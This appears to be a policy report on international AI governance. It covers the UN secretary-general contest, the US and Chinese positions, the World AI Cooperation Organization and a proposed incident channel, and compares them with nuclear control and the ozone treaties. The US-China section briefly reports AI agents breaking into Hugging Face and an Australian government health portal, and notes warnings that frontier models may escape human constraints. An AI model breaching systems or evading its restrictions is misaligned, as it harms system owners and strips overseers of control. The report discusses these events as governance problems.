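A candidate for secretary-general needs at least nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member before the General Assembly can appoint them. In the tenth informal poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development agency, led with 11 votes in favour and four against. Two of the votes against came from permanent members, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026).

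Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight votes in favour and one permanent member against her. Rafael Grossi, who runs the International Atomic Energy Agency, had seven in favour and three permanent members against him, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. Some diplomats think one of the UN's under-secretaries-general could act as caretaker from January. A caretaker could keep the Panel and the Dialogue running but would have little authority to press governments for a new framework.

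## The United States and China

Whoever succeeds Guterres will have little influence over frontier AI without the cooperation of the United States and China. Companies in these two countries build nearly all frontier models, so an agreement that neither government joined would not cover most of the important laboratories, except where a company wanted to sell in a member's market.

Each government also watches the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The leader then fears that common limits would erase its lead, and the follower fears that they would keep it in second place.

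### The American position

The Trump administration is willing to discuss AI with other governments but does not want it governed internationally. After the summit with China in September 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States has asked the G20, the group of large economies it chairs this year, not to govern AI, and in February it voted against the appointment of the UN's Scientific Panel. At home, the administration favours voluntary measures, such as the company code of September 2026.

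Trump's language grew milder during the autumn. In September he dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) also reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the next day.

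It is hard to tell how much of this is policy. In Shenzhen Trump also told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". If he objects only to globalist rules, he could still make a deal with China, but if he objects to robust rules, he could accept only a weak deal.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with Beijing, argues that cooperation and competition are separate subjects. He told CNBC on 20 November that the United States "must stay ahead", that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that strong American laboratories are the best defence against them. His claim about the source of attacks does not fit the events of the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health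 data portal.

Washington can also slow Chinese AI without an agreement, by restricting chip sales, so it has less to gain from limits that would also apply to itself. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy, under licence, is the second-tier H200. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's own department was tightening the controls while he prepared to discuss shared risks.

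### The Chinese position

China's official position dates from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2023. In the version submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, China (2025) describes AI governance as a task common to all countries that affects the fate of humanity. It says states should give equal weight to development and security, and build open, fair and effective arrangements through dialogue. Few governments would disagree with these principles, which do not specify what a developer must do.

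Beijing is more specific about the forum, and at talks with the United States in 2024 it called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated in September 2026 that the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The UN suits China well because developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly, and many of them share China's emphasis on access to technology.

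Chinese leaders were no keener than Trump to slow AI development. ChinaTechNews.com reported that when Amodei called for slower development in September, the leadership and Chinese-backed media accused him of fearmongering to preserve the American lead. Trump had made almost the same accusation with the countries reversed. Both accusations are plausible, since a pause can favour whoever is ahead when it starts, or whoever cheats.

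China's tone has changed too. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it makes it harder to argue that Beijing regards loss of control as an American invention. On 19 November Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

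### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also proposed a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, on 26 July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai and meant to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

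Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists all the first signatories, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia and ten African states. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, among them Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik's Chinese service. None of the 38 current signatories is a G7 country, and China is the only one that is home to a leading frontier developer.

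Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, attributes the absences to American dislike of regulation and the EU's commitment to its own AI Act. It adds that even the wider European area stayed away because the Council of Europe promotes an approach based on human rights, but Serbia and Georgia are Council members and both signed. Kenya and South Africa also signed the Norwegian-Finnish Call for Control, so at least some signatories are joining whatever initiative is open to them rather than choosing China's side.

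The organisation's powers appear modest. According to RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, the organisation's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The Russian site Klerk.ru adds exchanging experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and introducing AI in industry and medicine. Neither list includes inspecting laboratories or restricting dangerous models, so the body that governments signed up to looks more like a development agency with an interest in standards than a regulator. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, used China's 2025 proposal as the starting point for a much stronger institution, with authority to monitor compliance and prevent the concentration of AI.

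That probably helps explain its speed. Less than a year passed between proposal and signature, far less than the Council of Europe needed for its convention. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), China was the first of the 38 to approve it, and the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November. Klerk.ru says the agreement itself enters into force on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and has probably confused the two.

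There is some tension between founding this organisation and calling the UN the main forum. Its seat is in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the depositary, which keeps the treaty and receives notice of each ratification. Beijing says the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter and complements the UN's work. Guterres seems to accept this. He attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

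The two can easily coexist while the Shanghai body trains engineers and shares software, but standards could make this harder. If the body's members adopt one set of safety tests and the Paris Call's signatories another, a developer may have to satisfy both, and a government with few experts will have to decide which results to trust.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They discussed risks and governance, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). The head of the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese delegation, while the American delegation came under the National Security Council and the State Department.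 Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of stabilising the relationship, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

Later that year, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. This is the two countries' clearest agreement on AI, partly because it concerns a single decision that neither government wanted to hand to a machine anyway. Little followed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on the subject.

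The talks resumed because Trump and Xi wanted them to. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Anthropic's Mythos model had recently shown both governments what such actors might obtain.

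Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and a plan to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House announced both late on 25 September, and China confirmed them the next day in nearly identical words.

The texts differed mainly in what they called the technology. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said that both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese text used "AI", and the foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The two governments thus gave different accounts of what they had agreed, although this particular difference is harmless.

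### How an incident channel would work

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The published text on the channel does not define an incident or specify what one side must tell the other. During preparatory talks, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which would leave each government to decide what it considers a threat.

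Suppose an AI agent developed in China accidentally shut down an American hospital through a cyberattack. The agent's developer would first have to notice and tell Beijing. Chinese officials would then have to judge the event serious enough to report, and reach their American counterparts before Washington concluded it was under attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would also have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system.

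Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel should be much more useful for accidents, since a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to announce it. A Chinese scholar, summarised in the newsletter aisafetychina, warned that the other side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A quick explanation could prevent that mistake if the other side believed it.

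Secrecy is another obstacle. Triolo said that how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A rival can learn what an agent can do from an honest account of how it escaped its restrictions.

In New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purposes, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He had earlier mentioned protocols to deal with uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

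The exchange of testing methods is the most promising part of this. Both governments gain if a dangerous model is caught before release, whoever built it, and experts can explain how they run a test without revealing how the model works. Tests for weapons capabilities are riskier to share, because a detailed test can also serve as a guide to making the weapon. The plan is only to share methods, however, and neither government has offered to let the other's experts test its companies' models.

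### The unwritten understanding on military AI

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese readout mentioned greater cooperation on AI in general terms, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

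On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a written joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). It reaffirmed an existing position, so it required little of them. A written rule on military AI would have been new, and their armed forces would have had to work out what it meant.

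Bessent's version does not make clear which decisions it covers or say what it means for a human to be involved. He referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions" in the same sentence, and the second category is much smaller. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved, but may only be repeating the machine's recommendations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. He said China's army wants AI precisely so that it can decide faster than its adversaries.

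The United States is moving in the same direction. On 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment in military uses of AI, but Congress has passed neither. The understanding, which for now rests on one American official's account, may still have some value as a signal from both leaders if Xi confirms it.

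### The November exchange and the summit in Miami

The September announcements promised an exchange under the new dialogue in November. Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen summit would advance it, and the leaders discussed AI there. But news reports up to early December mention no separate session of officials and no working incident channel. The two governments moved faster on trade, and their new Board of Trade first met, by video, on 13 November, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

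Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Neither government has published plans for AI there. Since Washington has asked the G20 as a whole not to govern AI, any progress will probably come from the two leaders' own meeting, where they will also need time for chip controls and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. An agreed definition of "incident" and a named office on each side would be a realistic result. McGuire thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

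### Whether a bilateral deal should come first

Amodei has argued that stricter regulation of frontier AI requires the United States and China to cooperate. The reason is the race to the bottom that Guterres described. No third government can assure either country that the other is restraining its companies. Two governments can also agree faster than 193 and can discuss secrets that they would never share at a UN meeting. But Amodei also wants to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power, which weakens his case in Beijing.

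Supporters of bilateral talks may expect little from them. The Chinese scholar in aisafetychina's account called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended narrow steps, such as technical exchanges on safety tests, joint exercises and agreed terminology. Each step is meant to make the next one easier. That may work, but the gap after the 2024 talks shows how easily progress can stop after the first one.

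The argument against leaving negotiations to the United States and China is that they would settle matters that affect everyone. Guterres said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". An American company's AI agent reportedly entered an Australian government system, for example, and a channel between the United States and China would not have warned Australia. Two governments bargaining alone will also tend to focus on the risks they fear from each other. They have less reason to discuss who compensates a bank in Barbados or whether safety tests work in African languages.

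Those who want a bilateral deal first usually assume that other countries can join later, but the two governments disagree about that. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, with the UN at the centre. Kratsios said the dialogue must not lead to global governance at all. If his view prevails, the process will end with a bilateral deal, and the countries waiting to join will be left out.

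Limits on how capable AI models may become, or on how fast companies develop them, need agreement from the United States and China first, because a limit that binds neither country would achieve little. Other countries can adopt common test methods, incident reporting and liability rules before those two agree. The EU can already demand test results from companies that sell there, and a group of buyers can agree on what it will accept.

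The incident channel could also serve other countries with little extra effort if Washington and Beijing promised to pass alerts on to any third country whose systems are affected. Their September announcements contain no such promise, and a government in Australia's position would have good reason to ask for one before the channel opens.

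## Nuclear control from the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

Like the United States and China today, the United States and the Soviet Union once discussed common rules for a technology in which one of them led. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up on conditions that the Soviet Union refused. Governments then spent more than twenty years building a more modest system, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and a treaty obliges most states to admit its inspectors. Many proposals for an international AI body use the IAEA as their model.

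### A plan for international ownership

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission. Five consultants to the US State Department, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, worked out what the United States might propose to the commission. In March, their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) recommended international ownership of the dangerous parts of the atomic energy industry. Historians call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the two men who led the work.

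The consultants did not believe that inspection alone could work. A 1972 Congressional Research Service study, available on GovInfo, sets out their reasons. Making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector in a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended. Inspection would need a great many experts, and good scientists would not want to spend their careers as policemen. Rival governments would also suspect one another of cheating, which would tempt each to start a secret programme first.

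The consultants wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own the uranium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Countries would keep the safer activities, such as small research reactors. Any government that opened its own uranium mine would therefore be breaking the rules, whatever it meant to do with the ore. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that none gained much by seizing those on its territory. The consultants estimated that a country that seized its plants would need about a year to build a threatening number of bombs, which would give the others time to respond. They conceded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) that their plan would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly, which they expected to end anyway.

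Two of their technical assumptions were wrong. They thought engineers could "denature" nuclear fuel so that it worked in a reactor but not readily in a bomb, but 25 years later nobody had demonstrated this. They also thought uranium occurred only in a manageable number of places, but prospectors soon found it where nobody had expected it. Some of the world's best physicists had misjudged which parts of their own technology would be easy to control.

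### Baruch's penalties and the order of steps

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, partly because Congress trusted him. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining in national and private hands. In his speech of 14 June 1946, published as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations and said no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto that punishment.

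Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues had unanimously opposed the penalties. They accepted that their own plan was only a warning system and argued that absolute security was out of reach. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months, too little time for a debate in the Council.

The order of steps caused at least as much trouble. The Authority would first survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls and punishments were in operation, and Baruch gave no date for that. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021)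 calls this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have learned what it wanted in the early stages and then walked away having given up little.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. According to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would first outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, and a system of control would follow. Gromyko accepted that the Security Council might impose sanctions, but only if the veto remained. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he also said the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

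Each side's proposal required the other to give up its main advantage first. The Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States kept its weapons.

### Could the talks have succeeded?

The UN commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan at the end of December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. This majority could not secure the plan's adoption, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Talks dragged on until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

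Historians disagree about how much the negotiators were to blame. The GovInfo study suggests that Baruch was so sure he was right about the veto that he may have missed a chance to bargain, or at least to make the Soviets explain their own scheme. The Soviet position did shift slightly. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal from his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Soviet negotiators later offered periodic inspections of declared plants but almost ignored secret ones.

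Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed even with better diplomacy. They argue that any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had also started a crash programme to build a bomb. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his.

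Stalin's cables support this view. They show that he paid close attention to how the Soviet position looked, and Holloway finds no sign in them that Stalin thought an agreement possible or desirable. Baruch's stubbornness probably made Soviet intentions less clear to the United States but did not prevent a treaty. Both sides spent more time on the veto than its importance justified, because the only real punishment for a great power would have been war, whatever the voting rules.

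Some American officials also misjudged how long the US nuclear monopoly would last. In 1945 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, expected a Soviet bomb within three or four years, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought it would more likely take twenty. The Soviet Union took four years. Anyone who accepted Groves's estimate had little reason to make concessions in 1946.

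### Atoms for Peace and the hotline

President Eisenhower proposed a different approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly in December 1953. An agency would help countries use nuclear energy and make sure they did not use that help for weapons. Governments would keep their own plants and accept inspectors. Rydell points out in *Going for Baruch* that this was the arrangement the experts of 1946 had said would not work.

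The proposal in Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech was much easier to agree on than the Baruch Plan, because nobody had to disarm and most countries stood to gain something. Governments approved the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and it entered into force in July 1957, less than four years after the speech, with the Soviet Union among the members. At first, though, the agency could inspect only the material and equipment that states had placed under its supervision, often as a condition of buying them.

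The two superpowers reached a smaller agreement faster still. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link, which began working that August. It was a teleprinter line, not the red telephone of popular imagination, and written messages left less room for misunderstanding. The memorandum did not say what either side had to report, only that the link was for emergencies, but an annex specified the cable route, a radio backup and the equipment. The two governments had a working line ten months after the crisis. Washington and Beijing have published no comparable details for their AI incident channel. (A general duty to notify other countries of nuclear accidents came only in 1986, after Chernobyl.)

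### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the early 1960s four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the following decade. In 1958 Ireland had proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Negotiators finished the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, and it entered into force in March 1970.

The treaty divides states into two classes. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections the agency uses to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. In return, these members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the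 five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

The NPT imposes the obligation and the IAEA checks compliance, a division of labour that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends for AI. Nearly every state has joined the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. These four and the original five make nine nuclear powers today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty is part of the reason, but so are American security guarantees to countries such as Germany and Japan, and the cost of a weapons programme.

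The weapon states kept their side of the bargain less well. They were still adding to their arsenals in the mid-1980s, when the total was well over 50,000 weapons. Many other governments still resent this, and the treaty gives them no means to enforce the promise. The NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading, according to research summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025).

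### How safeguards work

A state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and keeps accounts of it. Each plant records what comes in, what goes out and what remains. Inspectors compare these records with the state's reports, count items, weigh containers and take samples for analysis. They can also measure some material inside closed containers by the radiation it emits.

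Inspectors cannot watch every site continuously, so they put seals on containers and install cameras. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened the container since their last visit, so they don't have to measure its contents again. If a seal is broken or a camera has failed, they no longer know what happened between visits and may have to repeat the measurements.

The agency's basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Critics have long argued that a skilled designer would need less. Inspectors try to detect the loss of this much material early enough for other governments to react, which for separated plutonium means within about a month.

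An imaginary plant that handles plutonium shows why this can be difficult. Its accounts for one year look like this:

| Plutonium | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| In the plant at the start | 120 |
| Received during the year | 800 |
| Shipped out during the year | 790 |
| Expected at the end | 130 |
| Measured at the end | 122 |
| Shortfall | 8 |

The plant's accounts are short by one significant quantity, possibly enough for a bomb. But every figure in them comes from an inexact measurement. Suppose the combined error has a standard deviation of 1 percent of the 800 kilograms received, or 8 kilograms. Even if nobody took anything, measurement error alone would produce a shortfall of 8 kilograms or more in about one year out of six, so inspectors cannot accuse a government on that evidence.

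Inspectors could set the alarm at an apparent loss that a plant with no theft would exceed by chance in 5 percent of years, which is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 13 kilograms. But if someone stole 8 kilograms, the alarm would sound only about a quarter of the time.

If better instruments cut the standard deviation to 2 kilograms, the alarm level falls to 3.3 kilograms, and inspectors would detect a theft of 8 kilograms about 99 percent of the time. Without any theft, an 8-kilogram shortfall would appear by chance about once in 30,000 years. Even then, the inspectors would know only that the accounts are wrong. Plutonium sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, so they would check the seals and recordings and ask the operator to clean out the equipment before they spoke of diversion.

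The difficulty grows with the size of the plant. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, and 1 percent of that is ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan reported that its older, smaller plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than calculations predicted. Investigators attributed most of the gap to waste, radioactive decay and faulty estimates. More frequent inventories help at large plants because less material passes through between counts, but a thief can respond by taking less each time.

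### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT at the start and let inspectors visit its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The inspectors found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and gave inspectors the right to look almost anywhere. Within months they discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. One of its methods used huge electromagnets, a technique from the Manhattan Project that most experts considered obsolete. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

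Accurate accounts had not helped, because Iraq had left the important activities out of them. The consultants of 1946 had warned of a similar problem, writing that it is easier to discover an operation that should not exist at all than the misuse of a lawful one. Their plan would have outlawed any enrichment plant outside the Authority's control. The NPT lets a state enrich uranium if it declares the plant, and before 1991 the agency rarely looked for undeclared plants.

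In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can accept on top of their existing agreements. They must then report on much more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit other locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but it remains optional. Iran applied it without ratifying it, then stopped in 2021.

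The IAEA also cannot enforce compliance when it detects a violation. It can refer the case to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto the response. In 1992, inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The agency reported the case to the Council the following year, but North Korea went on to test a bomb in 2006. Baruch's objection to the veto was impractical in 1946, but he had identified a weakness that remains today.

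### How far the analogy with AI holds

Nuclear safeguards depend on physical material. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific materials, which are unevenly distributed around the world. Few countries can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and both processes need large plants. Inspectors can weigh the product and check whether any is missing.

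A trained AI model is a file, so someone can copy its weights without removing the original, and the owner's inventory would show nothing missing. A government can lock up plutonium it recovers, but it cannot know that it has found every copy of a model. AI also has no natural equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends largely on physics, while AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

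The advanced chips used to train models are a better match for uranium, because they are physical objects from a few suppliers. Hatz reports that several researchers therefore want to adapt nuclear controls to chips. According to the same literature, however, chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and controls on them do little once someone has released a model's weights. Chips also have far more lawful uses than plutonium, and counting them does not reveal what their owner is training.

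Nuclear technology and AI also differ in who owns and uses them. States controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, when its commercial value was uncertain, whereas private companies build most frontier AI, and businesses and households already use it widely. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country able to retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but nobody can see a point at which better AI would stop being useful. That makes it harder for whichever rival is ahead to accept a limit as part of a deal.

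The bombing of Hiroshima made radical proposals for nuclear control respectable, but governments still reached no agreement in 1946. It also led Stalin to speed up the Soviet programme. Advocates of AI rules often regret that no comparable event has persuaded governments of AI's dangers, but a visible AI disaster might likewise lead governments to compete harder.

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it shows what is unlikely to work. The Baruch Plan's failure in 1946 suggests that the weaker side will not accept a plan that asks it to reveal its secrets while the leader keeps its advantage. Iraq shows the risk of inspecting only what a government or company declares, which for AI could mean missing an entire data centre.

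The exchange behind Atoms for Peace may be easier to copy than the inspections. Countries accepted inspectors partly because they got nuclear technology in return. Most UN members now want computing power and skills more than they want safety rules, so offering computing power and skills together with the rules could attract them. But sharing nuclear technology also had risks. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

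## The ozone treaties and the climate panel

The treaties that protect the ozone layer have no inspectors like the IAEA's, yet states have complied with them unusually well. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which required almost nothing of them. Two years later they agreed to binding cuts under the Montreal Protocol, and they have tightened it several times since. They took a similar first step on climate change, with far more scientific advice, but emissions kept rising.

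### A convention without limits

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in many spray cans, refrigerators and foams, release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer and crop damage. By the early 1980s the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had restricted CFC spray cans.

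When treaty talks began in 1982, these countries wanted everyone else to do the same. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its companies little because they had idle plants. Each side proposed a rule it already met, and neither gave way. The convention therefore obliges states to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", but it does not limit any chemical.

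The Vienna Convention was valuable mainly because it kept governments talking. They agreed to continue negotiating a protocol, with 1987 as the target. When British scientists reported two months later that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than 30 percent, the negotiators already had a forum and a timetable.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. It needed only 11 ratifications, but those states had to account for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances, so small consumers could not have brought it into force by themselves.

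Governments tightened the limits on CFCs twice in five years:

| Agreed in | CFC limits for developed countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | None |
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20 percent cut from 1993, 50 percent cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

A country's consumption is its production plus its imports, minus its exports. Each chemical has a weight that reflects how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11, a common CFC. CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8, so a country that gave up 8 tonnes of CFC-11 could use 10 more tonnes of CFC-113. Governments limited the total damage and left companies to find the cheapest way to reduce it.

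The parties can bring forward a deadline by an "adjustment", which needs no new ratification. They try to reach consensus first. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. The adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, about six months after formal notice. The US Senate accepted this arrangement in 1988 by 83 votes to none.

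Adjustments apply only to chemicals the protocol already covers. Adding a new group requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies had adopted as substitutes for CFCs. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, counted 164 parties to the amendment, whereas every UN member has joined the protocol.

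The parties review their limits at least every four years, using reports from three expert panels. The science panel covers the atmosphere, and another covers the effects on health and the environment. The third reports on technology and costs, and many of its members come from industry. It can tell governments, for example, that hospitals still need a chemical for asthma inhalers but refrigerator makers have an alternative. The WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) adds that the science panel alerts the parties to new problems between reports.

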